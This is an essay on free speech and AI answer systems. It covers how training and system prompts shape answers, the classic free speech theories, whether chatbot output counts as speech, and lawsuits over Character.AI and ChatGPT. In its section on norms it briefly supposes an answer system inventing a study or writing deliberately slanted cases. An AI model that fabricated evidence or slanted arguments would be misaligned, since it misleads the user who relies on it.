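# Free Speech and AI Answer Systems

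## What is an AI answer system, and what is free speech for?

An AI answer system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and composes a reply, instead of listing or ranking what other people have written. The best-known examples are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous collections of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which it does repeatedly to produce new text piece by piece. People ask these systems questions they might once have taken to a library, a newspaper or a knowledgeable friend, including questions about politics, religion and medicine.

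Freedom of speech is the much older idea that people should be able to say, hear and read things without interference, even things that others find wrong or offensive. The philosophers who developed the classic arguments for it were thinking of pamphlets, books and public meetings, where the words come from human authors. Whether their arguments also apply to answers composed by AI depends partly on how the answers are produced and partly on whom the arguments were meant to serve.

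### How a composed answer differs from a search result or a feed

A search engine ranks pages. The user sees who published each one and can skip the first result for the fourth. A social media feed distributes users' posts, and its algorithms determine what people see first and next (Étienne Brown, *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both can bury an opinion, but when they do, the person who wrote the page or post has lost an audience and has reason to complain.

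When an answer system declines to set out an argument, there is no post to restore and usually no author to protest. Étienne Brown points out that a rule against certain answers would not stop the user from speaking or make it harder for her to reach anyone. She would lose only the reply, which makes her at most an "audience of one". The reply is also private. A newspaper's rivals can read its front page and attack it, but only the user sees what a system told her, and another user may get a different answer to the same question.

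AI answer systems also bring gains. *Speech in the Machine* (2023), by the writers' organisation PEN America, distinguishes ChatGPT from earlier AI tools, such as song recommenders and transcription services, by its ability to hold a conversation and generate text. A user can object, ask for evidence or request the opposing case, which a printed page does not allow.

Search engines and answer systems overlap in practice. Search engines now place composed summaries above their links, and many answer systems search the web and link to what they found. Since one product can do both jobs, the useful question is whether the user is currently reading somebody's page or text the system has just composed.

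### Where an answer gets its shape

Suppose a user asks for the best case for making citizens pass a knowledge test before they may vote. Few people like the idea, but it is lawful to argue for it in any liberal democracy. Its serious defenders have included John Stuart Mill, who wanted to withhold the vote from anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic. Southern states in the US used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from the polls. The answer this user reads will depend on choices other people made at about five points.

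Developers first choose the training data, deciding which sites and books to collect, in which languages, and what to discard as junk or toxic. A model trained on the philosophical literature on voter competence can restate it. If the developer heavily filtered out offensive material, the model may be able to recount the history of literacy tests but little of the philosophical argument.

Post-training then teaches the model how to behave. People, or other models working from written rules, grade sample answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Tone, disclaimers and the habit of declining certain requests come largely from this stage. Grading can also have unintended effects. For example, graders who mark down anything that seems to demean a racial group may produce a model that refuses the voter-test argument, although nobody at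 the company ever considered voter tests.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The operator writes it, and may be the developer or another firm that has built a product on the model, such as a homework helper instructed to avoid politics. An operator can rewrite the system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so it is the obvious place to start for an owner who wants to change the answers quickly.

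If the system searches the web, the model receives the retrieved pages along with the question and relies on them in its reply. The search engine's ranking therefore still shapes the answer, though the user doesn't see it. If the search returns five pages on voter suppression and none on political philosophy, the reply will make a grudging case. Finally, separate filtering software may check the question or the draft reply and block it, even if the draft is excellent.

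An AI answer system may therefore omit an argument because of sparse training data, an accident in how its answers were graded, a cautious filter or a deliberate instruction, and these causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. This is a problem for free speech theory, which often judges restrictions by their purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that a noise curfew and a ban on a disfavoured opinion may silence the same person, but only the ban is meant to control what people think.

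### Truth, self-government and autonomy

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues against silencing opinions because people can be wrong. If a silenced opinion is true, everyone else loses the chance to correct a mistake. If it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. Mill adds that anyone who suppresses an opinion is claiming to be infallible and deciding the question for other people.

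Mill takes up the natural reply: governments levy taxes and wage wars on fallible judgement, so why may they not suppress pernicious opinions on the same footing? His answer is that people are entitled to act on a belief because it has survived open attempts to refute it. To forbid the attempts is to destroy the grounds for confidence. Nor does it help to say that the opinion is harmful instead of false, since its harmfulness is also a matter of opinion and needs the same discussion. (This last step bears directly on AI refusals, because developers tend to justify them by harm.)

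Mill's argument rests mainly on the interests of listeners. He says that silencing an opinion robs those who reject it even more than those who hold it. An answer system looks promising by that standard, because it can give anyone, at any hour, the strongest objections to what they already believe. But Mill also thought people should hear an opposing case from someone who believes it, and an answer composed by an AI system is a poor substitute for that. Scale is another concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia reads Mill as claiming that open discussion doesn't guarantee truth but does better than an arbiter who declares some views true and suppresses the rest. When only a handful of companies run these systems, and each gives a very large public a single reply to a question, each company somewhat resembles that arbiter.

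The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn based his argument on voting instead. In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), he asks the reader to picture a town meeting. The moderator keeps speakers to the subject, and twenty people who share an opinion have no claim to read out the same speech twenty times. But "everything worth saying shall be said", because the citizens who will vote have to understand the choice. The moderator may cut off a speaker for rambling or abuse, but never because the view seems false or dangerous. Here too, speech is valuable for what it does for the hearers' minds. Meiklejohn adds that the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech but permits laws that enlarge it, for instance through education or a better flow of information. His theory is therefore more open to government action than Mill's.

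An answer system is like the moderator in that it has limited room and must decide what deserves a place, but the two differ in important ways. The meeting can overrule its moderator, while users have no comparable power over a developer. Everyone in the hall also hears the same speech, so a neighbour who knows better can correct the speaker. A user who asks an answer system about voter tests reads the answer alone, with no one else there to correct it.

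Arguments from autonomy begin with the individual's right to make up her own mind. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon gave the best-known version, which focuses on the audience, in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, his principle limits the justifications a state may offer for restricting speech, rather than listing protected acts. The state may not justify a restriction on the grounds that people will come to hold false beliefs, or that they will do harm because the speech persuaded them it was worth doing. A state that relied on either justification would be deciding for its citizens what they may find convincing. Under this principle, the state may still punish someone who makes threats, orders a crime or supplies new means to commit one.

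That line is useful for answer systems because it separates instructions for making a weapon from an argument that a war was just, even where both might lead to deaths. But Scanlon later called the account it rests on "mistaken in important respects", as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer records in *On the Distinction Between Speech and Action*. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) has taken up the argument again, while granting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

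Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and lawyer, objects to theories of free speech based only on the interests of the speaker or only on those of the listener. *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (Shiffrin 2011) starts from the thinker, who is both. Thinkers have an interest in believing true things, using their imagination, becoming distinct individuals, and being known by others as the people they are. They need speech for all of this, because people can't see into one another's minds, and many thoughts take definite form only once a person has put them into words and looked at them from outside. Shiffrin compares heavy restriction of speech to solitary confinement, which severely damages prisoners' grasp of reality by leaving them no one to test their perceptions against. The theory also covers far more than politics, since Shiffrin holds that thoughts about death or friendship are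 as central to a person as thoughts about government, and thinks it strained to defend Stravinsky's music on the ground that it serves democracy.

The thinker-based view both supports and weakens the free speech case for answer systems. Someone who types out a half-formed idea and argues it through with a chatbot is doing roughly what Shiffrin describes. Yet Shiffrin also lists an interest in forming beliefs through processes that are not largely scripted by outside forces, and gives business speech weaker protection because market pressure so strongly shapes its content. On this account, much of the good in conversation comes from access to other minds, and it is far from obvious that a chatbot offers one.

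Mill, Meiklejohn and the early Scanlon all find most of the value of free speech in what it does for the audience. So the lack of a human author does not by itself exclude an AI answer from the scope of free speech. It does weaken arguments based on a speaker's interest in expressing who she is and what she stands for. Who, if anyone, holds a speaker's right in the output is a separate dispute, as is the strength of the user's right to receive it.

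### Coverage, protection and the limits of law

Schauer defines a free speech principle as one that gives speech more protection from restriction than other acts with equally bad consequences would get. A text is covered if the principle applies to it, and protected if the principle also bars the state from restricting it. Tushnet (2017), in *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, gives the American legal version. An activity is covered if courts assess regulations of it under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's free speech guarantee, and it is protected from a regulation that violates that guarantee.

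Much speech falls outside coverage. Schauer's *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* lists antitrust law, securities regulation, criminal solicitation and most of the law of evidence as areas where American law controls what people say and the First Amendment never comes up. Other speech is covered but not protected. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many defenders of hate speech laws accept that a racist tract expresses a sincere view on a political subject, but argue that its harm outweighs the value of expressing that view. Most ordinary communication is both covered and protected.

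A columnist's case for voter tests would have both on any of the theories above, while a fraudulent bank email would have neither, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone can therefore consistently hold that AI outputs fall under the free speech principle and support a law against some of them.

All this concerns the state, and mostly the law of one country. Law is a poor guide to what free speech morally requires. Some legal systems protect too little speech, for example by making an exception for blasphemy, and a legal system might also protect too much. In *The Free Speech Principle*, Alexander Brown (2024) separates philosophical principles from the doctrines of any particular court, and argues that even the philosophical "principle" is a cluster of different principles.

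A legal right to free speech normally binds governments, so a company that declines to answer a question does not usually breach it. But free speech is also a wider social value. Mill denied that the people have a right to coerce opinion, "either by themselves or by their government", and Schauer observes that corporations and private universities face questions about who may say what, regardless of constitutional law. Even in a country with full constitutional protection, unpopular arguments could be hard to find if the few sources that most people consult all decline to give them.

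### Three questions in one request

The user who wants the case for voter tests raises three questions, and debates about "free speech and AI" regularly run them together.

One question is whether the state may interfere with the answer. Étienne Brown imagines two governments. The first worries about safety and orders developers to adopt state-approved moderation rules, which would cover conspiracy theories as well as weapons and self-harm. The second worries about liberal bias and orders that political answers reflect diverse viewpoints. The first might forbid the case for voter tests, and the second might require it. Scanlon's 1972 principle would rule out the ban if the reason for it were that readers might be persuaded. The requirement is harder to judge. Meiklejohn might think it enlarges discussion, but someone with Mill's distrust of official judgement would ask who decides which viewpoints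 count as diverse.

Another question is whether the company must let its system make the argument. Suppose no government is involved and the system refuses, or gives only a few weak sentences and a lecture. The user has probably suffered no legal wrong, but she has still lost what Mill and Shiffrin thought worth protecting. However, the developer may not want its product to argue for something the developer finds repugnant, and the user can still go to a library. How much the refusal matters depends a good deal on whether she will go, and on whether rival systems also refuse.

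The remaining question is whether the answer meets the norms of good speech. Say the system complies, and invents a study in which voter tests improved public policy. Or it tells the user, when she asks about the history, that literacy tests were applied fairly. Or it writes a dull case for voter tests and an eloquent one for universal suffrage. Nobody has censored anything here. The faults are untruthfulness and unfairness, and a critic can condemn them without thinking that anyone should have blocked the answer. (One-sidedness alone is no fault in this instance, since a one-sided case is what she asked for.)

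Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A developer may have the right to resist a government order to answer a user's question, and still treat the user badly by refusing. It may be legally free to give slanted answers and still deserve blame for them. In discussing hate speech, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even if people have a moral duty not to say something, it may be too dangerous to give the state the power to enforce that duty. Requiring access to answers raises the same problem. A law that compelled every developer to provide the case for voter tests would get this user an answer by giving officials a say in what the systems tell everyone else.

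## Is a machine's answer anyone's speech?

The user who asked for the case for voter tests received six paragraphs of argument. If a newspaper columnist had written them, a government that wanted to ban them would have to consider the columnist's right to publish. But nobody at the company that runs the system has read these paragraphs, and perhaps nobody there agrees with them, so it is unclear whether banning such answers would silence anyone.

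The main candidates for speaker are the AI system and its developer. Philosophers have written mostly about the system, while American lawyers have focused more on the developer, since companies can go to court and have begun to claim a right to free speech there.

### Could the AI system hold the right?

The philosophers John Basl and Joseph Bowen (2020) have a short argument against AI rights of every kind, free speech included. Étienne Brown sets it out in four steps, which in slightly plainer words are:

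1. An AI system is a potential holder of rights if it has well-being, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.
2. It has well-being only if it is conscious.
3. AI systems are not conscious.
4. So AI systems cannot be said to have rights.

The opening premise relies on the idea that rights protect interests. Rust damages a bridge, but it isn't bad *for* the bridge, and nobody thinks the bridge has a right to fresh paint. As worded, though, the premise makes well-being sufficient for rights, and the conclusion follows only if well-being is necessary for them. Otherwise, a system without well-being might have rights on some other basis.

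Christian List (2021) separates non-derivative rights, which belong to beings that matter in themselves, from derivative rights, which people grant to an entity for somebody else's sake. A corporation can own a building and sue over a contract because this serves the humans around it, and nobody has to believe that the corporation has feelings. List doubts that AI systems could have non-derivative rights, because he thinks these require phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be the system) and that current computers lack it. He is more willing to call AI systems agents, though agency in his sense doesn't by itself give a system rights. On his account, a fairly autonomous system is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

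Even if Basl and Bowen are right about consciousness, the law could still give an AI system a derivative right to speak. Anyone who proposes such a right has to name the people it would serve, and the argument is then about those people and what they need.

Their other premises are open to dispute. Someone who thinks that well-being consists in getting what one wants may deny that it requires consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that no one is in a position to assert the third premise, because competing theories of consciousness imply contradictory conclusions about the same system, and he doesn't expect experts or the public to find out soon which conclusion is correct. Brown notes that this uncertainty might be a reason to grant AI systems some rights as a precaution, since wrongly denying them rights could be a grave mistake.

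But the precaution would not obviously extend to speech. A hen is very probably conscious, which is a reason to keep it out of a cramped cage but not a reason to give it a right to free speech. That right depends on having an interest in speaking. Shiffrin, for example, finds that human thinkers have interests in being known and in working out their own thoughts. Nobody has shown that an AI system has such interests, and they can't be inferred from the mere possibility that it feels something.

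Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn (2025), drawing on the philosophy of language, argue that AI systems cannot make assertions, because only a speaker whom others can sanction can assert anything. It is bad for a friend who keeps giving wrong directions when people stop believing her, but a faulty thermometer is no worse off when people stop trusting it. They argue that language models are like the thermometer in this respect, because even if a model is sensitive to negative feedback, losing credibility is not bad for it.

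If they are right, AI answers are not assertions, but they could still be another kind of speech. Free speech also covers novels, songs, jokes and questions, none of which need to assert anything. The argument does point to something odd about AI answers, though, which is that the company is the party that can suffer in court or in the market when an answer is false.

The opposing case comes from two American law professors, Toni Massaro and Helen Norton. In 2016 they wrote that AI systems may be smart enough, and independent enough of any human director, for their speech to count as "theirs, not ours". They also found nothing in existing American law that ruled out speech rights for such systems. One line of cases offers some support for their view. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court asked whether the law in question abridged expression that the First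 Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether a corporation could have speech rights. An essay on voter tests seems to be that sort of expression, even if an AI system wrote it.

Courts haven't been as generous to every unusual speaker. In *Machine Speech* (2013), the legal scholar Tim Wu gives the example of Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners trained him to say things like "I love you" and collected donations from passers-by. When their city in Georgia demanded a business licence, they argued, among other things, that the city was infringing the cat's freedom of speech. A federal appeals court answered in 1983 that a cat is not a person under the Bill of Rights.

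Wu tries to explain why corporations have speech rights and Blackie the cat does not, while schoolchildren have weaker rights than adults. The best explanation he finds is that protection depends on the quality of the speech, particularly whether it reflects intelligent choices. By that standard, he classed the computers of 2013 with Blackie, "at least at this stage". His examples included car alarms, navigation software and a program that made playlists. Today's answer systems would do far better, so anyone who still wants to exclude them from speech protection needs a different reason.

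In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the legal scholar Peter Salib observes that the US Constitution at present protects only the speech of humans within the country's jurisdiction. That excludes most of the world's people as well as machines. Salib's point is a good answer to Massaro and Norton about current American law, but it has no bearing on the moral question, because a dissident in another country has a moral right to speak whether or not the US Constitution covers her.

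In 2022 Garvey, another legal scholar, defended speech rights for some types of AI. Wu had argued that those who handle information without identifying with it are not speakers. Garvey replied that this standard is too demanding even for people. Drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral judgement, he argued that unconscious emotion, not reflection, produces some of what humans say. If unreflective human speech still counts as speech, he saw no reason to exclude machines for lacking reflection.

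Brown answers that humans can endorse or reject what they have said, even if they don't always do so. A man who snaps at a colleague can think it over that evening and either stand by the remark or take it back. Brown doubts that an AI system can do this. That is hard to maintain as a claim about behaviour, because a current system asked to reconsider its essay on voter tests may well withdraw one claim and defend another. Brown's point has to be that the system has no real commitment behind this behaviour, one it could betray. Whether such a commitment exists is about as uncertain as whether the system is conscious.

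I think there is no good case today for treating an AI system as having a right to free speech for its own sake, though the reasons for this could change.

### From search results to composed answers

The developer is a more familiar kind of claimant. It is a legal person, and its employees have opinions and make many choices about what the system will do.

Technology companies claimed that their programs' output was protected speech well before chatbots. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma gave Google's page rankings full First Amendment protection. In 2012 Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk argued that the Amendment protects Google's search results. The natural comparison is with a newspaper editor, who doesn't write everything the paper prints but chooses and arranges it. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court stopped Florida from making newspapers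 print replies by candidates they had criticised. A company that designs a program to rank the best pages first can say that it is choosing and arranging too.

Wu objected that the usual test for such claims is too broad. If any program that sends its audience a message is speaking, then so is a car alarm, whose message everybody understands. He proposed looking at function instead, and argued that American courts already did this without saying so. They tend to deny speech rights to businesses that merely carry or process words chosen by others, such as telephone companies, couriers and typewriter makers. They also tend not to protect information that works as a tool. One appeals court compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and courts have treated faulty charts as defective products without any free speech analysis.

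Wu's approach gives a mixed result for answer systems. The developer isn't much like a telephone company, because its system composes the words. Many answers are still tools, such as a unit conversion or a route to the airport. The essay defending voter tests is not a tool, because all of it is political argument. But Wu also asks whether the company knowingly selects the content and identifies with it. By that standard, the developer looks rather like Royal, because it has never seen the essay and might well disown it.

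In 2023 Volokh returned to the subject with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, this time to write about language models. In their introduction, reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* post, they are "inclined to say yes" to First Amendment protection for AI output. They argue that a company that develops generative AI, along with its senior staff, can use it to guide the creation of speech in line with their own preferences and ideologies. They don't treat the program itself as a rights-holder.

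Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, spells out how. Developers curate the training data, fine-tune the model and build in safeguards, and some of them advertise "uncensored" models as a selling point. He compares a company that builds a system to give reliable answers with a publisher who founds a newspaper to give reliable news. It shouldn't matter, he argues, that the company trains a model where the publisher hires reporters. (He thinks the users' own interests are probably a stronger ground for protection, but that is a separate argument.)

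The newspaper comparison leaves out the reporters. They are speakers themselves, so somebody meant each sentence in the paper, even if the publisher hadn't read it. Without them, the publisher's general policy would be the only basis for calling the paper anyone's speech.

A developer that calls its system's answers its own speech will also find it awkward to disown one that turns out to be libellous. Section 230, an American statute, shields online services from liability for what other people post. Volokh argues that it doesn't protect AI companies from suits over output, because their own programs compose it.

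### Can a developer mean a sentence it cannot foresee?

Salib thinks the developer's claim fails because nobody with speech rights communicates anything when a model answers. A person can speak through software, for example by choosing to praise Donald Trump and building a bot that reposts such praise. But a bot that reposts everything except praise of Joe Biden doesn't send a pro-Trump message, because almost all of its posts have nothing to do with either man.

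Salib argues that the makers of general language models don't try to limit the outputs to a particular message. They want a system that can discuss anything. GPT-4, for example, could describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers very probably had no views to share. Makers don't usually regard it as a malfunction when a model expresses an opinion they reject, and Salib treats any match with their own opinions as a coincidence.

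Salib argues that post-training shapes a model's answers without making them the developer's speech, because instilling values in a speaker doesn't make the speaker's words one's own. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, nobody takes the remark as a message from the mother, who may dislike Aunt Jennifer intensely. Likewise, if a developer trained a model to hold Buddhist values, those values would determine very little of what it said about the weather, mathematics or the Beatles.

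This argument is persuasive for questions about the corn rootworm and for most of what people ask, but less so for subjects on which the developer has taken a position. If the company writes in the system prompt that voter tests are unjust and that the model should say so whenever they come up, the message is the company's, even though the wording will differ between users and the model will sometimes fail to comply. Similarly, an employer who tells a spokeswoman to deny a rumour has issued a denial, even if she picks the words. Salib grants that a model will usually repeat a text verbatim when told to, and regards this as an edge case. Instructions on a single political topic are a more important exception, because an owner with strong opinions might write exactly that kind of instruction.

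The comparison with a child is also persuasive partly because a child is clearly a speaker herself. When she says she loves her aunt, we have no reason to look for another author. It is less clear that an AI system is a speaker, and its answers may have no other author either.

Salib argues that a company can't claim the output as its speech simply because it owns the system. He reads *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) to mean that corporations have speech rights only because the people who make them up do. On that reading, if no human at the company has said anything, the output isn't the company's speech.

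In *Speech Certainty*, Mackenzie Austin and Levy (2025) set a stricter condition, arguing that words are a person's speech only if she is certain what they are when she speaks. She may choose them badly or be misunderstood, but she knows what she said. In their view, a programmer who writes every rule by hand meets this condition, even if the rules include an element of chance. A machine-learning program works out its rules from data and uses them to make predictions that are sometimes wrong. Its makers cannot be certain what it will produce, so Austin and Levy conclude that the output isn't their speech and that the First Amendment doesn't protect it.

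Austin and Levy's main target is social media. A platform that uses machine learning to enforce a ban on hate speech will inevitably publish some, and cannot know when or where. Austin and Levy conclude that the platform isn't speaking through the algorithm, but it could equally mean that the platform has a policy and enforces it imperfectly. A newspaper with a firm rule against printing rumours will eventually print one, and readers will still know that it opposes the practice. The argument is stronger against composed answers than against moderation, because the developer is uncertain about every word of an answer, not only about the occasional mistake.

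Dylan Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, reaches the same result for the moment of generation with a simpler argument. He would deny the output protection because it isn't human, and points out that the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech without some connection to a user or receiver. This avoids hard questions about how certain a speaker has to be, but it doesn't fully answer the developer's argument that humans at the company are speaking through the machine.

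The person who typed the question may also be the speaker. Cass Sunstein has argued that the AI is her instrument, so a ban on the output restricts her. Salib disagrees, and imagines Amber asking her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. The poem is Betty's, including any mistake about the ingredients. If Amber then walks down the street chanting it, she makes it her own speech. By the same reasoning, the user who agrees with the case for voter tests and posts it under her name is speaking when she posts it, but wasn't when the text appeared on her screen.

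### Does training a model count as expression?

A developer might give up the claim that an AI system's sentences are its own speech, but still claim the rules and training behind them as speech. Salib distinguishes the outputs from the act of influencing them, and accepts that the act might sometimes be expressive. Two doctrines in American law could apply to such a claim.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the leading recent case on editorial judgement. Texas and Florida had passed laws to limit how social media platforms moderate posts, on the grounds that the platforms discriminated against conservatives. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that platforms make expressive choices when they use their standards and guidelines to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order. The First Amendment protects those choices. But Austin and Levy stress that the Court based this conclusion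 on an incomplete factual record, which the lower courts would have to develop.

In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined platform owners who simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. If a large language model decides what is hateful, she asked, has any human made an expressive choice? She suggested that technology may weaken the link between the removal of a post and a person's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, asked whether decisions that even a model's makers don't really understand are as expressive as human ones. Four of the nine justices, as Volokh points out, have raised the question, though none of them decided it. He accepts that similar arguments apply to the creation of content.

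Barrett's example suggests a way to sort what happens in training. If people at a company decide that its system should not write propaganda for terrorist groups, put the rule in writing and train the model to follow it, they have made a choice much like a platform's, and the machine carries it out. That company has a decent argument under *Moody*. A company whose model refuses to argue for voter tests only because of a grading accident has made no such choice, and it would have to claim as its editorial judgement something it may not know about. Neither case fits the precedent perfectly, since a platform chooses among posts that people have written and an answer system produces new text.

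Some scholars would reject the editorial comparison, arguing that these systems only predict. West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2025) make that argument about social media recommendations, which estimate what each user will engage with. Brown replies that people can have expressive reasons for predicting one thing rather than another. A platform owner might promote posts that appeal to users who normally disagree, because she thinks polarisation is bad for democracy. His reply applies fairly well to language models. Predicting the next word in a huge collection of text expresses little, but developers use post-training to steer the model towards answers they consider good.

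The other doctrine concerns expressive conduct and comes from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). A student protesting the Vietnam War hung an American flag upside down with a peace symbol taped to it. The Supreme Court protected the display because he intended to convey a particular message and viewers were very likely to understand it. The test has covered flag burning and armbands. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* describes the general threshold for protection as low and notes that recipes and instruction manuals have met it. Wu thinks the *Spence* test defines speech too broadly, since a political assassination also sends a clear message.

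Training a general model probably still fails this test. The developer wants a useful product, and it is hard to name a message that training as a whole conveys. It is less clear whether individual acts within training fail. Salib notes that a person who rates an answer may be expressing an opinion about an idea, or may be more like a factory worker who rejects a faulty brake shoe.

Another problem is that users usually can't tell a deliberate refusal from an accidental one. Brown doubts that users would see any particular message in a guardrail that keeps a conversation from becoming too sexual. A developer that announced a rule and its reasons would have a stronger case, because users could then recognise the refusal as a statement.

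These are tests of American law, and a developer's moral claim doesn't depend on passing them. People who build a system can sincerely object to having it argue for a cause they find repugnant, and that objection deserves some weight. But the objection is to what they must build, and most answers have nothing to do with it. An order to train a model to praise the governing party would directly override their convictions, while a ban on recipes for nerve agents would hardly affect them. There is also reason to be wary of corporate speech claims in general. Brown mentions American companies that have invoked the First Amendment to sell patients' prescription records or to avoid displaying the full price of airline tickets.

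Salib's practical worry is that if AI outputs are protected speech, laws against the most dangerous ones will have to survive the strictest constitutional tests. Volokh answers that existing exceptions to free speech would still apply. They disagree partly about how far judges would stretch those exceptions to cover a new kind of danger, which no court has yet had to decide.

### Garcia and the Florida State University suit

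The first prominent American test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's teenage son killed himself after conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI that was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, among other claims.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. It argued that the suit would violate "the public's right to receive protected speech", and that the medium made no difference. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that the outputs of language models lack human intent and so should not qualify as speech. It also argued that the question needed a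 factual inquiry and was not ripe for a decision.

Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on 21 May 2025, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She said the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" would be speech.

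News coverage made the order sound broader than it was, though Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, added "at least for now". The judge had declined to rule that the output was speech, but had not ruled that it wasn't. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* describes the defence as a claim of speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker", but the argument quoted above was about the public that receives the speech, and the company's case did not depend on the chatbot having a right of its own.

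Free speech advocates nevertheless criticized the order. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, urged immediate review of it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) begins with the judge's remark about strung-together words and calls her conclusion contrary to law and logic. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts the order with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in which, earlier the same year, a Georgia state judge had seemed more willing to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no higher court will decide the question in that case.

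OpenAI faces a similar dispute over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. The widow of one of the dead sued in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she says that the alleged gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built the system to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

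OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment cannot shield the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

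The court may not need to decide whose speech the answers were. If OpenAI's fault was a failure to alert anyone, the complaint concerns how the company handled a warning sign, and it hardly matters who authored the replies. If the fault was that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, the speech question is much harder to avoid. A reply about a building's busiest hours falls between these two cases. It states a plain fact, which people publish freely, but on Wu's view it might also be a tool, like the navigational chart.

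Families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI in the United States. In April, Miller (2026) wrote in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that their suits could let courts decide definitively whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that Reese Gourley, who survived the Florida State shooting, filed his own suit against OpenAI in August. As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the widow's case.

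## Do people have a right to receive a machine's answers?

Suppose the six paragraphs defending voter tests have no speaker. The system has no rights, and the company neither wrote the paragraphs nor believes them. The user still wanted to read them, and she does have free speech rights. Companies have used this argument too. The judge in *Garcia* doubted that a chatbot's output was speech but let the company rely on its users' rights.

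The listener-based argument has two premises. Freedom of expression includes receiving information and ideas as well as sending them, and the right to receive them does not depend on the source having rights. If both are true, a state that restricts what an answer system may tell people interferes with their freedom of expression and owes them a justification. The argument establishes that freedom of expression covers the system's outputs, but leaves open which outputs the state may still restrict.

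The example of dead authors makes the second premise seem less odd. Volokh notes that courts periodically hold that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet living people have a protected interest in reading Aristotle or Machiavelli. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski similarly argues that if a government censors a political novel, readers have the same complaint whether Tolstoy or an algorithm wrote it.

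### A Belgian Marxist and his American audience

Ernest Mandel edited a socialist weekly in Belgium and had written a two-volume work on Marxist economics. In 1969 graduate students at Stanford invited him to a conference, and professors at other universities also invited him. American law barred foreigners who advocated "world communism" unless the Attorney General granted a waiver. Mandel had received waivers in 1962 and 1968, apparently without knowing it, but this time the government refused, saying that he had strayed from the stated purposes of his 1968 trip. One charge seems to have concerned a New York reception where someone auctioned French student posters to pay for protesters' legal defence. He gave one of his speeches by transatlantic telephone.

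When *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, both sides agreed that Mandel himself had no constitutional right to enter the country. The professors relied on their own right to hear him. The government answered that they could read his books or arrange a telephone link. The Court was reluctant to dismiss the professors' claim for that reason, because face-to-face debate may have qualities that a book lacks, and it cited earlier decisions that recognised a right to "receive information and ideas". But the professors lost by six votes to three. The majority held that if the Attorney General had a legitimate and genuine reason to refuse a waiver, courts would not weigh that reason against the interests of people who wanted to meet the visitor.

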